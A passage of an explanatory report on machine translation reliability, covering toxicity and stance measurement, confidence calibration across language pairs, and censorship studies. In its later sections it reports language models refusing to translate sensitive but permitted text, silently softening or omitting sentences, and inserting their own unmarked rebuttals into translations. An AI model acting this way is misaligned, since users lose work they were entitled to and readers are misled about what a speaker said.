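That conclusion applies mainly to harmless text, because all the source sentences were harmless. The researchers acknowledge that such sentences may rarely provoke the problem. Angry posts and reports of violence would be a harder test. The figures also count flags rather than confirmed errors, so some may be the classifier's mistakes. OmniTOX's AUROC averaged 0.86 across 30 languages with human labels, ranging from 0.66 to 0.97 by language. Its accuracy in most of the other 1,570 or so languages is unknown.

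The method would suit the Facebook post well, but it would not help with *emmerder* translated as "to bug", because it does not measure toxicity that a translation removes. It also gives a single toxicity score, so it would have trouble distinguishing a vulgar insult from one that demeans the poor.

### Changes of stance

A translation can also make a text more favourable or more hostile to its subject even when no single word is clearly wrong. *Biases in Translation* (Shafiabadi and Yvon, 2026) examines whether translation changes a text's *stance*, the position it takes on an issue, by comparing source texts with their translations using two standard statistical tests.

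*McNemar's test* looks only at the texts whose stance changed. If m texts moved from support to opposition and n moved the other way, the usual form of the statistic is

(m − n)² / (m + n)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If 40 posts moved towards opposition and 10 towards support, the result is 900 / 50, or 18, which is strong evidence of a shift. The other test, a *two-proportion Z-test*, compares the share of texts with a given stance before and after translation.

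Shafiabadi and Yvon checked the tests on translations they had deliberately distorted by different amounts, and the results varied with the degree of distortion. They then evaluated twelve multilingual models and found that none reliably preserved stance in every translation direction they tested.

Earlier results were less clear. *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) examined three translation models and five languages, and found some shifts in sentiment but none consistent enough to suggest that translation itself was biased. Sentiment, a broader measure than stance, is whether a text sounds positive or negative, and it can stay the same while the stance changes. "Sadly, the court upheld the ban" and "Sadly, the court lifted the ban" are both negative, but they take opposite positions on the ban.

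These tests detect an overall drift across many texts, but they don't identify which texts need a flag. If translation moved 25 posts towards opposition and 25 towards support, McNemar's statistic would be 0, even though all 50 translations would give readers the wrong idea of what the writer thinks.

Comparing the stance of each translation with that of its source, one pair at a time, would produce many false alarms. Suppose a classifier chooses between support and opposition and is wrong 10% of the time in each language. If its mistakes in the two languages are independent, the labels will differ for 18% of faithful translations. A test on thousands of texts is better suited to finding the translation directions in which a system tends to shift opinions, so that developers can correct the system or check those directions more closely.

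## How far confidence can be trusted from one language pair to another

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted an Instagram message in Kannada, the state's official language, paying his respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's automatic English translation said that Siddaramaiah had died. It began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B.", according to Orie's CNN report, *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*. Two days after the post, a Meta spokesperson apologised and said the company had fixed "an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation". PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* gives no explanation beyond an error by Meta's translation model. The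 day after the apology, Instagram's translation said that the dead actress was paying "his last respects". Siddaramaiah's office had asked Meta to suspend Kannada translation until it was reliable, and warned that many users might not realise they were reading a machine translation.

In January 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wrote a post in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, thanking the country's president for his greetings on India's Republic Day. In its English translation, Grok, the AI assistant built into the social network X, changed the occasion to Independence Day, placed the celebrations in the Maldives, and added a claim that the Maldivian government had been involved in "anti-India campaigns", according to NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"*. Neither that article nor Deccan Chronicle's *Grok AI Mistranslation of PM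 Modi’s Maldives Post Sparks Online Row* includes a reply from the company.

It is unknown how confident Meta's system or Grok was, but both translations had visible signs of error. Meta's first sentence breaks off after "actress B.", and Grok's text opens with "Sukuriyya", apparently the Dhivehi for "thank you", then refers to "this Sukuriya government". A simple check for broken sentences and untranslated words might have caught both. But Kannada and Dhivehi are low-resource languages, and a developer who relies on confidence scores for them needs to know whether a score of 0.9 means the same thing as it does for French.

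### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A tester takes translated passages that people have marked as right or wrong, sorts them into bins by the system's confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its passages that are right:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

Here n₁ is the number of passages in the first bin, N is the total number of passages, a₁ is the share of the first bin's passages that are right, and c₁ is their average confidence. Suppose the first bin has 600 passages with an average confidence of 0.95, and 95% of them are right. The second has 400 passages with an average confidence of 0.80, but only 70% of them are right. The first bin adds nothing to the ECE and the second adds 0.4 × 0.10, so the ECE is 0.04.

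A *reliability curve* plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share that are right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal. Where the curve falls below the diagonal, the system is overconfident.

Both can look perfect when a tester pools language pairs. In this example, a service handles 10,000 passages and gives every one of them a confidence of 90%:

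| | Passages | Right | Confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pair | 8,000 | 7,600 (95%) | 90% | 0.05 |
| Small pair | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 90% | 0.20 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 90% | 0 |

The confidence is wrong for both pairs, but the errors cancel out across the two. In the small pair, the service estimates the risk of a mistake at 10% when the true risk is 30%, so users see three times as many mistakes as predicted. For the earlier weather report, with its 20% threshold, the service would flag nothing in this pair.

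A low ECE within one language pair also does not show that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, points out that a model which is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer has an ECE near zero, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Measuring how well confidence separates the two requires another metric, such as AUROC.

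ECE is also an average, so it is a poor guide to very small risks. In the earlier example, where accusations had a reported risk of 0.2% and a true risk of 2%, the gap would add at most 0.018 to the ECE, and developers would normally consider even a total of 0.018 very good.

### Why quality scores differ between pairs

COMET, the most widely used family of learned quality metrics, predicts the score a human rater would give a translation, not the probability that the translation is right. Some versions need a human reference translation, and others, such as COMET Kiwi, do not.

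The human ratings used to train COMET vary by translation direction, partly because the systems people rated were better in some directions than in others. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that in COMET's usual source of training data, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was lowest for German to Czech (0.51) and highest for Hindi to Bengali (0.91). A model trained on these ratings can learn that translations in a certain direction usually score well, and let that influence how it scores a new one.

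To test this, the researchers retrained COMET after removing some of the ratings for English to Chinese. A fixed set of Chinese translations averaged 0.770 with all the ratings, 0.751 without the best-rated quarter, and 0.789 without the worst-rated quarter. Removing the worst-rated quarter also raised the average for English to German from 0.770 to 0.783, so ratings for one language pair can shift scores for another.

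In one test, COMET Kiwi gave empty translations an average score of 0.32 from English to German and 0.54 from German to English. A service that accepted every translation scoring above 0.5 would therefore accept a typical empty translation into English but reject one into German.

*XQ-MEval (2026)* compared nine translation directions more systematically. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert serious errors into professional translations from English, had native speakers remove unsuitable errors, and combined the rest into translations with one to five errors each. If scores were comparable, translations with the same number of errors would score about the same in every language. With one error, the standard deviation of COMET's averages for the nine languages was 2.5% of their mean. With five errors, it was 7.6%. For xCOMET, the spread grew from 10% to 29%. The 2022 version of COMET Kiwi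 varied less, at 2.4% to 3.8%, but the 2023 version reached 19%. The bias was therefore mostly largest for bad translations, where a warning matters most.

Planted errors are only roughly equal in severity, since losing a clause may do more damage in one sentence than another. The results still agree with those of the retraining experiment, where the translations were identical.

The obvious correction is to measure how far a score lies from what is normal for its direction:

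z = (score − average for the direction) / standard deviation for the direction

In *XQ-MEval*, converting COMET's scores to z-scores within each translation direction raised their rank agreement with the number of errors in each translation from 0.42 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. A z-score of −1 still does not give the probability that a translation is wrong. It also depends on the sample, so if most translations in a direction are bad, a bad one will look normal.

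Other estimators show the same problem on a larger scale. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on professional translations in 41,412 directions. A reliable estimator should score nearly all of these close to 1, yet in 7,562 directions, or 18.3%, even the highest-scoring estimator averaged below 0.5. Estimators did better when their documentation listed the target language than when it listed only the source language. That is mildly encouraging for Kannada to English, but an estimator must still process the Kannada accurately to detect that a translation reports the wrong person's death.

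Language models acting as judges can score text too high, a less cautious error than scoring good translations too low. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight evaluators score the same chatbot answers in 23 languages. Languages with less training data tended to get higher scores, by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. With one threshold for all languages, the share of answers the scoring models accepted differed by as much as 43 percentage points between languages. The evaluators usually agreed on which of two answers was better, so the standard test, which measures only that, did not reveal the problem. Scores tended to be higher where the model was less certain about the text.

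These findings do not quite contradict each other, because Ibrahim and colleagues' directions include many languages far more obscure than Hindi and Hebrew, the ones Zhou and colleagues' judges scored most generously. But they rule out a simple adjustment such as "subtract ten points for low-resource languages". They also cast doubt on Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion to use, in each direction, the estimator that gives professional translations the highest scores. An estimator that gave every translation a top score would pass that test, so the test needs bad translations too, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge.

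COMET scores are not comparable across language pairs, so one option is to compare translations only within a pair. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had language models translate European Parliament speeches in 420 directions to test whether some parties' speeches were translated better than others'. They ranked the eight parties by COMET score within each direction, gave 0 points to the lowest and 7 to the highest, and added up the points. These ranks are useful for comparing groups, but a reader cannot use them to judge whether one translated speech is right.

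### Language models' confidence by language

General language models can also give confidence ratings, in words or numbers. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tested this on translations from English into five languages. People had marked the errors in these translations. The researchers asked each model to rate every word with either a number from 0 to 1 or a label from "very uncertain" to "very certain", without mentioning that the translation was its own. For comparison, they used *token entropy*, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

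These are the results for Llama 3 70B. The last two columns give the F1 score for finding wrong tokens, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect F1 is 1.

| Target language | ECE, numbers | ECE, labels | ECE, entropy | F1, labels | F1, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Hindi | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
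| Japanese | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Russian | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Calibration differed more between methods than between languages. Entropy had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in every language but was poor at finding mistakes. In Japanese, its ECE was 0.06 and its F1 was 0.04. Most tokens were correct, so high confidence on nearly every token was well calibrated but almost useless for flagging errors. F1 also tends to be lower where errors are rarer, so the Japanese figure does not by itself mean that the model's confidence is a worse guide to errors in Japanese than in Russian.

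Both models in the study also gave confidence scores only in multiples of 0.1, so the smallest doubt they expressed was 10%, far above the 0.5% threshold for flagging the quoted accusation.

All five languages are fairly well resourced, both models are now old, and none of the translations went into English. Evidence about low-resource languages comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. *Beyond the Final Layer (2025)* reports four comparisons between high- and low-resource languages, and calibration error was higher for the low-resource group in all of them. In one, it was 37%, compared with 17% for the high-resource group.

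*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared seven major languages across 23 model variants. The models were best calibrated in English, though not significantly better than in French. Confidence stated as a percentage was again the worst calibrated. Language still affected calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy. When some of the models answered in their own words, as a translation system must, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities averaged 0.54.

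Readers may misjudge even well-calibrated confidence when it is put into words. Terranova and colleagues asked people how confident an AI seemed when it used various phrases. Japanese speakers read the phrases meant to express high certainty as less certain than speakers of the other languages did. A note that a translation is "almost certainly right" may therefore need adjusting for each language it appears in.

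Grimbly tested whether models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Much of the gap may come from difficulty. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, lowering English accuracy to that of the African languages, the gap nearly vanished because confidence was also a poor guide on those questions. Most of the gap remained when the questions were matched for difficulty in English, but the models still answered the African versions less accurately, so this comparison did not settle the cause.

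The cause hardly matters to a reader, because either way confidence is least informative where the model makes the most mistakes. It matters more to a developer. If difficulty is the main cause, improving a model's Kannada should also make it better at recognising its Kannada errors.

### Thresholds for each direction

The easiest remedy is to set a separate confidence threshold for each translation direction. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had small models answer questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, ranked all the answers together by confidence, and passed the least confident to a larger model. With this single threshold, the proportion passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Passing on the same proportion from each language removed this difference and barely affected overall accuracy.

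Flagging the same share of output in every language pair would be a poor rule, though. In the earlier example, flagging the least confident 10% in each pair would produce 800 flags for the large pair, which has 400 errors, and 200 for the small pair, which has 600. Even if every flag in the small pair marked a real error, 400 errors there would go unflagged. The threshold has to depend on how often the system is wrong in each pair, and measuring that requires labelled translations.

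Suppose a developer wants a threshold that catches 90% of critical errors in one translation direction. If the labelled sample contains 50 such errors, the measured catch rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Finding 50 errors means checking about 900 passages if the error rate is 5.5%, or about 10,000 if it is 0.5%. The developer has to repeat this for every direction. Planting errors would take less work, but planted errors are easier to find, so they would make the threshold look safer than it is.

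Separate thresholds also require the system to recognise the source language correctly. Zhou and colleagues placed Hindi material inside English wrappers, and an ordinary language identifier labelled 44% of these mixed texts as English. Applying the English threshold to them raised the share that passed from 50% to 75%. Ordinary social media posts often mix languages too. A careful system would apply the stricter threshold whenever the source language is uncertain.

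### Recalibrating the scores

*Recalibration* converts a system's reported confidence into a more accurate one. A common method is *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled examples:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original confidence and p′ the corrected one. The small pair in the earlier example reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. If a is 1, b must be about −1.35 to correct this, which multiplies the odds of an error by 3.9. A reported risk of 1% then becomes about 3.7%. A reported risk of 0.2%, which is too low to justify flagging an accusation, becomes nearly 0.8%, which is high enough.

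This correction can fix a large error with little data. If 140 of 200 labelled passages are right, the true share probably lies between 64% and 76%, so the developer can tell that 90% is too high. But the example assumes that the odds shift by the same factor at every level of confidence. That is hard to check for risks as small as 0.2%, so the correction for such small risks is extrapolated from ordinary passages.

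Recalibration also can't improve the order of the scores. If a correct translation has a confidence of 0.8 and a wrong one has 0.9, Platt scaling with a positive a will change both numbers, but the wrong translation will still score higher. Grimbly measured the share of questions a model could answer in African languages if it answered only its most confident ones and kept its error rate no higher than in English. On the main test, that share was only 7.6%. Recalibration lowered the ECE in the African languages but did not change the share.

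A flagging system with the same problem would report accurate percentages, but it would have to flag nearly everything to keep unflagged passages as reliable as English ones. Further progress would need a better signal, which could come from training. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) brought models' probabilities closer to estimated quality by training on about 2,000 sentences per translation direction.

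### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns an unreliable estimate of uncertainty into a range with a guarantee. Zerva and Martins (2023) applied it to COMET in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, so that COMET gives each translation a range that should contain the human rating, instead of a single score.

The method starts with a set of translations that people have rated, which COMET has not seen in training. For each one, COMET predicts a score ŷ and some other method supplies a rough uncertainty δ. With y as the human rating, the program calculates how far off the prediction was:

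s = |y − ŷ| / δ

It then sorts these values. For a 90% guarantee with 999 rated translations, it takes the 900th smallest value, q. The range for a new translation runs from ŷ − qδ to ŷ + qδ. If COMET predicts 70 out of 100, δ is 10 and q is 1.5, the range is 55 to 85. A service could flag the translation if the lower end falls below the minimum score it considers acceptable.

With n rated translations and a permitted miss rate of α, the range contains the human rating with probability at least 1 − α and, under mild conditions, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Both limits hold even if COMET and the uncertainty estimate δ are inaccurate, but a poor δ makes q large and the ranges wide.

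Before correction, two common methods for estimating uncertainty produced ranges that were meant to contain 90% of human ratings but contained only 24% and 29%. Adjusting them to minimise an average calibration error raised both figures to only about 66%, while conformal prediction raised them to 90% and 91%.

But the guarantee holds only on average across all the translations, so the ranges can be too narrow for one language pair and too wide for another. With one method, the ranges contained 99% of ratings from English to Japanese but 79% from Tamil to English. When Zerva and Martins calculated a separate q for each pair, these figures became 91% and 88%.

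The ranges were harder to correct for bad translations. For the translations people rated lowest, one method's ranges contained the human rating less than half of the time. The researchers tried a separate q for each level of quality, but a program has to guess a new translation's quality before it can choose the right q, and its guesses are least accurate for bad translations. Coverage improved but stayed far below 90%. This is a serious weakness for flagging, which is meant to catch bad translations.

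The ranges were also wide, averaging 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations of the human ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a fixed range of 3.3 standard deviations would contain 90% of them without any estimator. This version of COMET used a human reference translation, so a live service would have to apply the method to an estimator that works without one. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) did this for six language pairs.

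Zerva and Martins cite about 1,000 rated translations as a reasonable size for the calibration set. With that many, the actual coverage of a 90% range will usually be between 88% and 92%. With 100, it could easily be 84% or 96%. A stricter guarantee needs more data. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.5% takes at least 199 rated translations, and at 199 the program has to use the largest error in the set as q, which gives very wide ranges. Separate guarantees for the 420 directions between 21 European languages would take about 420,000 rated translations at 1,000 each.

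### From general text to political text

Conformal prediction assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new translations and the rated ones were equally likely to have arrived in any order. In practice, new text has to resemble the calibration text. Giovannotti confirmed that the method needs this to work at its best. Thresholds and Platt scaling have no formal guarantee, but they depend on much the same assumption.

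Uncertainty ranges calibrated to contain the human rating 90% of the time can miss that target when only the mix of passages changes. Suppose that 90% of a calibration set is ordinary prose and 10% is allegations that only a verb form marks as hearsay. If the ranges contain the human rating for 92% of the prose and 72% of the allegations, the overall rate is 90%. On a political news feed where half of the passages are such allegations, the rate falls to 82%, even though the system does no worse on either kind of passage.

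No one appears to have published a test in which they calibrated a translation system on general text and then measured its calibration on political text. The closest evidence gives reason for caution. In Dinh and Niehues's tests, COMET Kiwi's scores agreed much less with human ratings on biomedical translations, although the language pairs also differed. Hossen and colleagues found that small models' low confidence helped identify the mistakes a larger model would correct in reading comprehension and topic classification. With the same models and languages, it was barely better than chance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because the small models were often confidently wrong.

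Lerner and Yvon's collection would be a natural place to start. It contains about 72,000 sentences from European Parliament speeches, each in 21 languages, with the speaker's party and the original language. But it includes only human translations, with no human ratings of machine translations, so someone would have to mark the machine errors. The speeches date from 2009 to 2011, and many translation models have probably trained on parliamentary proceedings like these, so they would look more accurate on this collection than they are on new speeches. Parliamentary speeches also differ greatly from Instagram posts, and the collection has no Kannada or Dhivehi.

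For those languages, a few hundred labelled political passages would be a realistic first sample. That is enough to discover that translations reported with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, and to set a cautious threshold, but far too few to support a claim of 99.5%. Until a developer has such a sample, the system should not show readers a percentage for that translation direction. It could instead show a notice that nobody has tested its confidence for Kannada to English, and flag passages by how much harm a mistranslation could do, starting with any translation that reports the death of the person who posted it.

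## Refusing, softening, omitting and commenting without notice

A system that can translate a passage correctly may still refuse to translate it, soften it, leave it out, or add a comment. The company behind the service may block certain subjects, or safety training may have made its language model avoid offensive text. The table shows how each response could affect Macron's remark about the unvaccinated.

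| Response | What an English reader might see |
|---|---|
| Flag | "I very much want to piss them off." *Note: the French verb is vulgar and can also mean "to hassle".* |
| Refusal | "I can't help with this text." |
| Softening | "I would like to make things a little harder for them." |
| Omission | The sentences before and after the remark, with nothing between them |
| Inserted comment | "I very much want to piss them off, which is an offensive thing to say." |

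A flag leaves the translation intact, so a reader who deletes the note still has everything Macron said and nothing he didn't say. The reader can't delete the inserted comment because the added words aren't marked. A refusal gives the reader no translation, but it is obvious, and the reader can try another service. Softening, omission and unmarked comments are *silent alterations*, because the system changes what the speaker said without telling the reader. A newspaper that prints a milder word and gives the original in a note has not made a silent alteration.

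### Omission

The most detailed evidence of omission comes from *Lost in Translation* (2024), by Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, published by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Between September and November 2023, they tested five translation websites available in China. Four belong to Chinese companies, and the fifth is Microsoft's Bing.

The researchers had a list of 18,863 people's names in Chinese and another of 505,904 keywords and keyword combinations that other products had censored. Their program joined many terms into one passage, submitted it for translation into English, and checked whether anything was missing from the result. Since a blank result could also mean a lost connection, the program added a line of digits, which the services copied unchanged. If the digits appeared without the text, the service had removed it. Bing removed everything at once, so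 for Bing the program counted blank lines instead.

The program then narrowed each passage down to the words that triggered the censorship. Baidu, for example, removed the Chinese name of the South Korean actor Jo Jung-suk because of its last character alone, 奭. The character resembles a person with a load on each shoulder, and people use it to mock Xi Jinping's claim that he used to carry 100 kilograms of grain.

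The researchers found 11,634 different rules in total. The counts below come from the keyword list, except for Alibaba's, which comes from the test of names because Alibaba limited the number of requests.

| Service | Rules found | What the user saw | Text it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 344 | An error message | Source only |
| Baidu | 131 | A missing line or sentence | Source and translation |
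| Bing | 31 | A blank result | Source only |
| Tencent | 2,452 | Usually a missing line or sentence | Source and translation |
| Youdao | 9,414 | A missing line or sentence | Source and translation, by different rules |

These counts don't show how much text each service removed. All five blocked Xi Jinping's name, which probably affected more text than blocking hundreds of obscure puns. Youdao's total may also be misleading. Some of its triggers were too strange for a person to have written, and Ruo and colleagues suspect that a trained classifier made some of the decisions.

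Most of the rules concerned politics or religion. Only one of the 286 rules that the researchers sampled and sorted was about erotic content. Tencent removed even the neutral sentence "Mao Zedong was a leader of China."

Only Alibaba displayed an error message, "Query csi check not pass", from which most users would have learned very little. Bing's blank result was also hard to miss, even without an explanation. Removing one sentence from a long article was the most deceptive response, because the rest would still read normally.

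Alibaba and Bing checked only the source text, and most of the rules were in Chinese, so their users probably lost less when translating into Chinese than from it. Bing applied its rules only to users in China, while the Chinese companies applied theirs everywhere. By one traffic estimate, nearly five million people outside mainland China used Baidu's service in April 2024.

These findings describe the services as they were in 2023. Even during the study, 4% to 5% of Tencent's rules stopped working, and the researchers did not test terms from breaking news. No one appears to have repeated the study or counted omissions in Chinese language models' translations. Counting those omissions would need a different method, because a language model can drop half a sentence and join the rest without a visible gap.

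A missing sentence, like a dropped "not", leaves no translated words to mark. A separate program could match the sentences in the source with those in the translation and insert "One sentence not translated" wherever one is missing. It would raise some false alarms because translators often merge two short sentences into one. Ruo and colleagues mention a prototype that highlights sentences missing from Chinese translations of books, but it was not generally available when they wrote.

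### Refusal

A refusal is obvious in a chat window but can go unnoticed in bulk translation. News monitors and online shops use programs that send text to a model piece by piece and join the results. If the model refuses one sentence by returning nothing and the program carries on, the final translation omits that sentence.

*MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) found such gaps while comparing translation systems for English and four Slavic languages. In March 2024, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 translate 997 general sentences in 20 directions. GPT-3.5 returned nothing 109 times (0.55%) and PaLM-2 did so 23 times (0.12%). The researchers checked every case and found that the sentences involved subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, killing, drugs or explosives. Google Translate skipped none of them, and its average quality was almost as high.

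At a refusal rate of 0.55%, a 200-sentence speech would lose about one sentence on average. If refusals were spread at random, about two-thirds of such speeches would have at least one gap. In practice they would be concentrated in certain speeches, so a speech about the budget would probably be translated in full, while one about a bombing might lose several sentences.

One of the models translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" correctly into Polish, but its safety filter blocked the Czech translation. Kot and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on the translation direction as well as the content. That may be true, but one sentence is weak evidence, because a model can also refuse a request it accepted a moment earlier. The GDELT Project, which offers searchable English machine translations of news in 65 languages, repeatedly asked PaLM to translate the same two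 paragraphs of a Chinese news story involving a customer and some hair dye. PaLM refused 6 times out of 11, according to the project's *More Experiments With LLM Translation*.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to retry. If each attempt was independent, a program that tried three times would have gotten at least one translation about 84% of the time. When retrying fails, the program can send the passage to a dedicated translation model, which will attempt almost anything. If that also fails, the program should mark the passage as untranslated.

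The gaps can also give readers of translated news a distorted picture. The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* reported that models refused far more often to translate news about discrimination, women's issues, LGBTQ+ people, indigenous peoples, Islam and other non-Western religions. The post gives no figures, but the pattern is plausible because an article about racist abuse often has to quote some of it, and a filter meant to stop racist language can also block the article.

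Training can reduce refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to translate posts and comments, many of them toxic, from 17 languages into English. The researchers then trained the model further on translation examples, and its refusal rate, as measured by a classifier, fell in every language.

People also checked samples of the original model's apparent refusals in five languages. The retrained model had translated every text in these samples. The classifier's accuracy varied by language. All the apparent refusals sampled in Thai and German were real, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic were, so the size of the improvement is uncertain in some languages.

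A model that never refuses may still weaken an insult. The Meta researchers ran an English toxicity classifier on the translations to see whether it could separate toxic posts from harmless ones. It did so better with the retrained model's translations in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones. Softening could explain the lack of improvement in the other six, but so could ordinary mistranslation, and the study did not separate the two. No one appears to have published refusal rates for the leading models of 2026 on political text.

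### Softening and inserted comments

Softening is harder to detect than omission because every source sentence still has a counterpart in the translation, as in the overly polite Tamil translations of Singlish insults. Software also can't treat every milder word as an alteration, since the target language may have no closer equivalent.

The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes bigger changes. Language models translating the news turned "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies", which can make an attack on Biden sound neutral. They also expanded "Biden" to "US President Biden", which is less clearly a fault because a human translator might do the same to help foreign readers. At the other extreme, the post reports that models could rewrite Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin.

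The post also describes models adding their own comments to translations without marking them. In its example, a Russian government statement reads "Russia will remain in Ukraine until it has removed all of the Nazis." The model translates this, then adds that the claim is false and serves to justify an unprovoked invasion. An analyst who reads only the English would think Moscow had admitted to lying.

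The post is undated, but a list of articles by its author, Kalev Leetaru, places it shortly after others from August 2023, so the models it describes are old. Leetaru writes that a model "might" do what the Russian example describes, so it is unclear whether any model produced exactly that text. The post is good evidence that the problem existed, but it gives no rates, so it doesn't show how common the problem was or is.

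Imminent, a publication of the translation company Translated, describes a subtler change, in which ChatGPT replaced the literal wording of a text about Mali with what the writer presumably meant. Guessing at intent often makes a translation better, and it would have prevented Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning". But a diplomat may choose a vague phrase on purpose, and a translation that makes the phrase more precise commits them to something they avoided saying.

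The closest recent figure for softening is that 3.9% of Skórski's Polish translations had minor problems, only some of which were softened tone. No one appears to have measured how often current models insert comments into translations. This should be fairly easy, because a program that matches sentences to find omissions would also find inserted sentences, which have no counterpart in the source.

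### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI used the February 2025 version to tell models to comply with requests to "transform" restricted or sensitive text. Transforming includes translating. The rule covered gore, erotica and sensitive personal data, among other things, and its one absolute exception was sexual content involving minors. Under this rule, a model should not refuse to translate a speech just because it is offensive.

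OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it now organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The permission to translate sensitive text therefore probably still applies, although the update removed some sections.

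Even when a system is allowed to translate a passage, it can be unclear how faithful the translation should be. A user who asks what a politician said presumably wants all of it, so faithfulness to intent favours keeping every insult. Harm minimisation could be taken as a reason to tone down a threat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) also lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims, and an offensive sentence can embarrass a company even when its model only translated it.

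A rule meant for ordinary conversation can also lead a model to rebut a text it was asked to translate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks why Ukraine's Nazi government started the war, a model should correct the premise before answering. But if the user pastes in a speech to be translated and it contains the same premise, the claim is the speaker's. A model that doesn't make this distinction will produce the kind of rebuttal that the GDELT Project described.

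Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude may decline all or part of a task but should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending it is complete. Applied to translation, this general rule would require Claude to tell the reader if it leaves out a sentence or softens an insult.

Written rules are only evidence of what a developer intends. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between such rules and what models do, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A developer would still have to test whether its models translate offensive speeches in full.

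### A false claim in a speech

The hardest case is a false passage that the system translates perfectly. Suppose a user asks for an English version of a speech that includes a line about removing all the Nazis from Ukraine. Nazis do not run Ukraine, but a reader who knows little about the war might believe the speaker.

The translation should still include the claim exactly as the speaker made it. A translation is accurate if it matches the speech, whether or not the speech is true. Someone who wants to refute the speaker needs the actual words even more than a supporter does. Inserting a rebuttal into the text makes the translation inaccurate, because the speaker never said it.

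That leaves the question of a separate note. Two different notes are possible here:

- "Russian officials often use 'Nazis' for Ukraine's government and army." This explains whom the word refers to. Russian listeners have heard it used this way for years, but an English reader might think of a small extremist group.
- "Ukraine's government is not a Nazi government." This is a fact check. It is true, but it would be equally useful to someone who heard the speech in Russian.

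The objection to both explanations and fact checks is that any note influences how people read a speech. Even explaining "Nazis" makes that sentence look more suspicious than the ones around it. A reader who sees one claim marked as false may also assume that the system has checked all the others, but no translation system can check every claim in a long speech. In a war, each side publishes its own fact checks, so the system would also have to choose which ones to rely on. If it checked one side's speeches more often, the other side would get less scrutiny.

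The objection is correct that no note is neutral, but leaving out a note influences readers too. Without the explanation, an English reader may think that Russia intends to fight only an extremist group, which is much less than the speaker meant. A ban on notes would leave that misunderstanding uncorrected.

A better rule is to add a note when readers of the translation would otherwise get less information, or a different impression, than the original audience got from the speech. The explanation of "Nazis" meets this test, but the fact check does not, because the Russian audience heard the same false claim without a correction. A chatbot should still answer honestly if the user asks whether the claim is true, and it can offer to check the speech after finishing the translation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) supports this restraint in general terms, since the company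 does not want its models to act on their own view of what is good for society.

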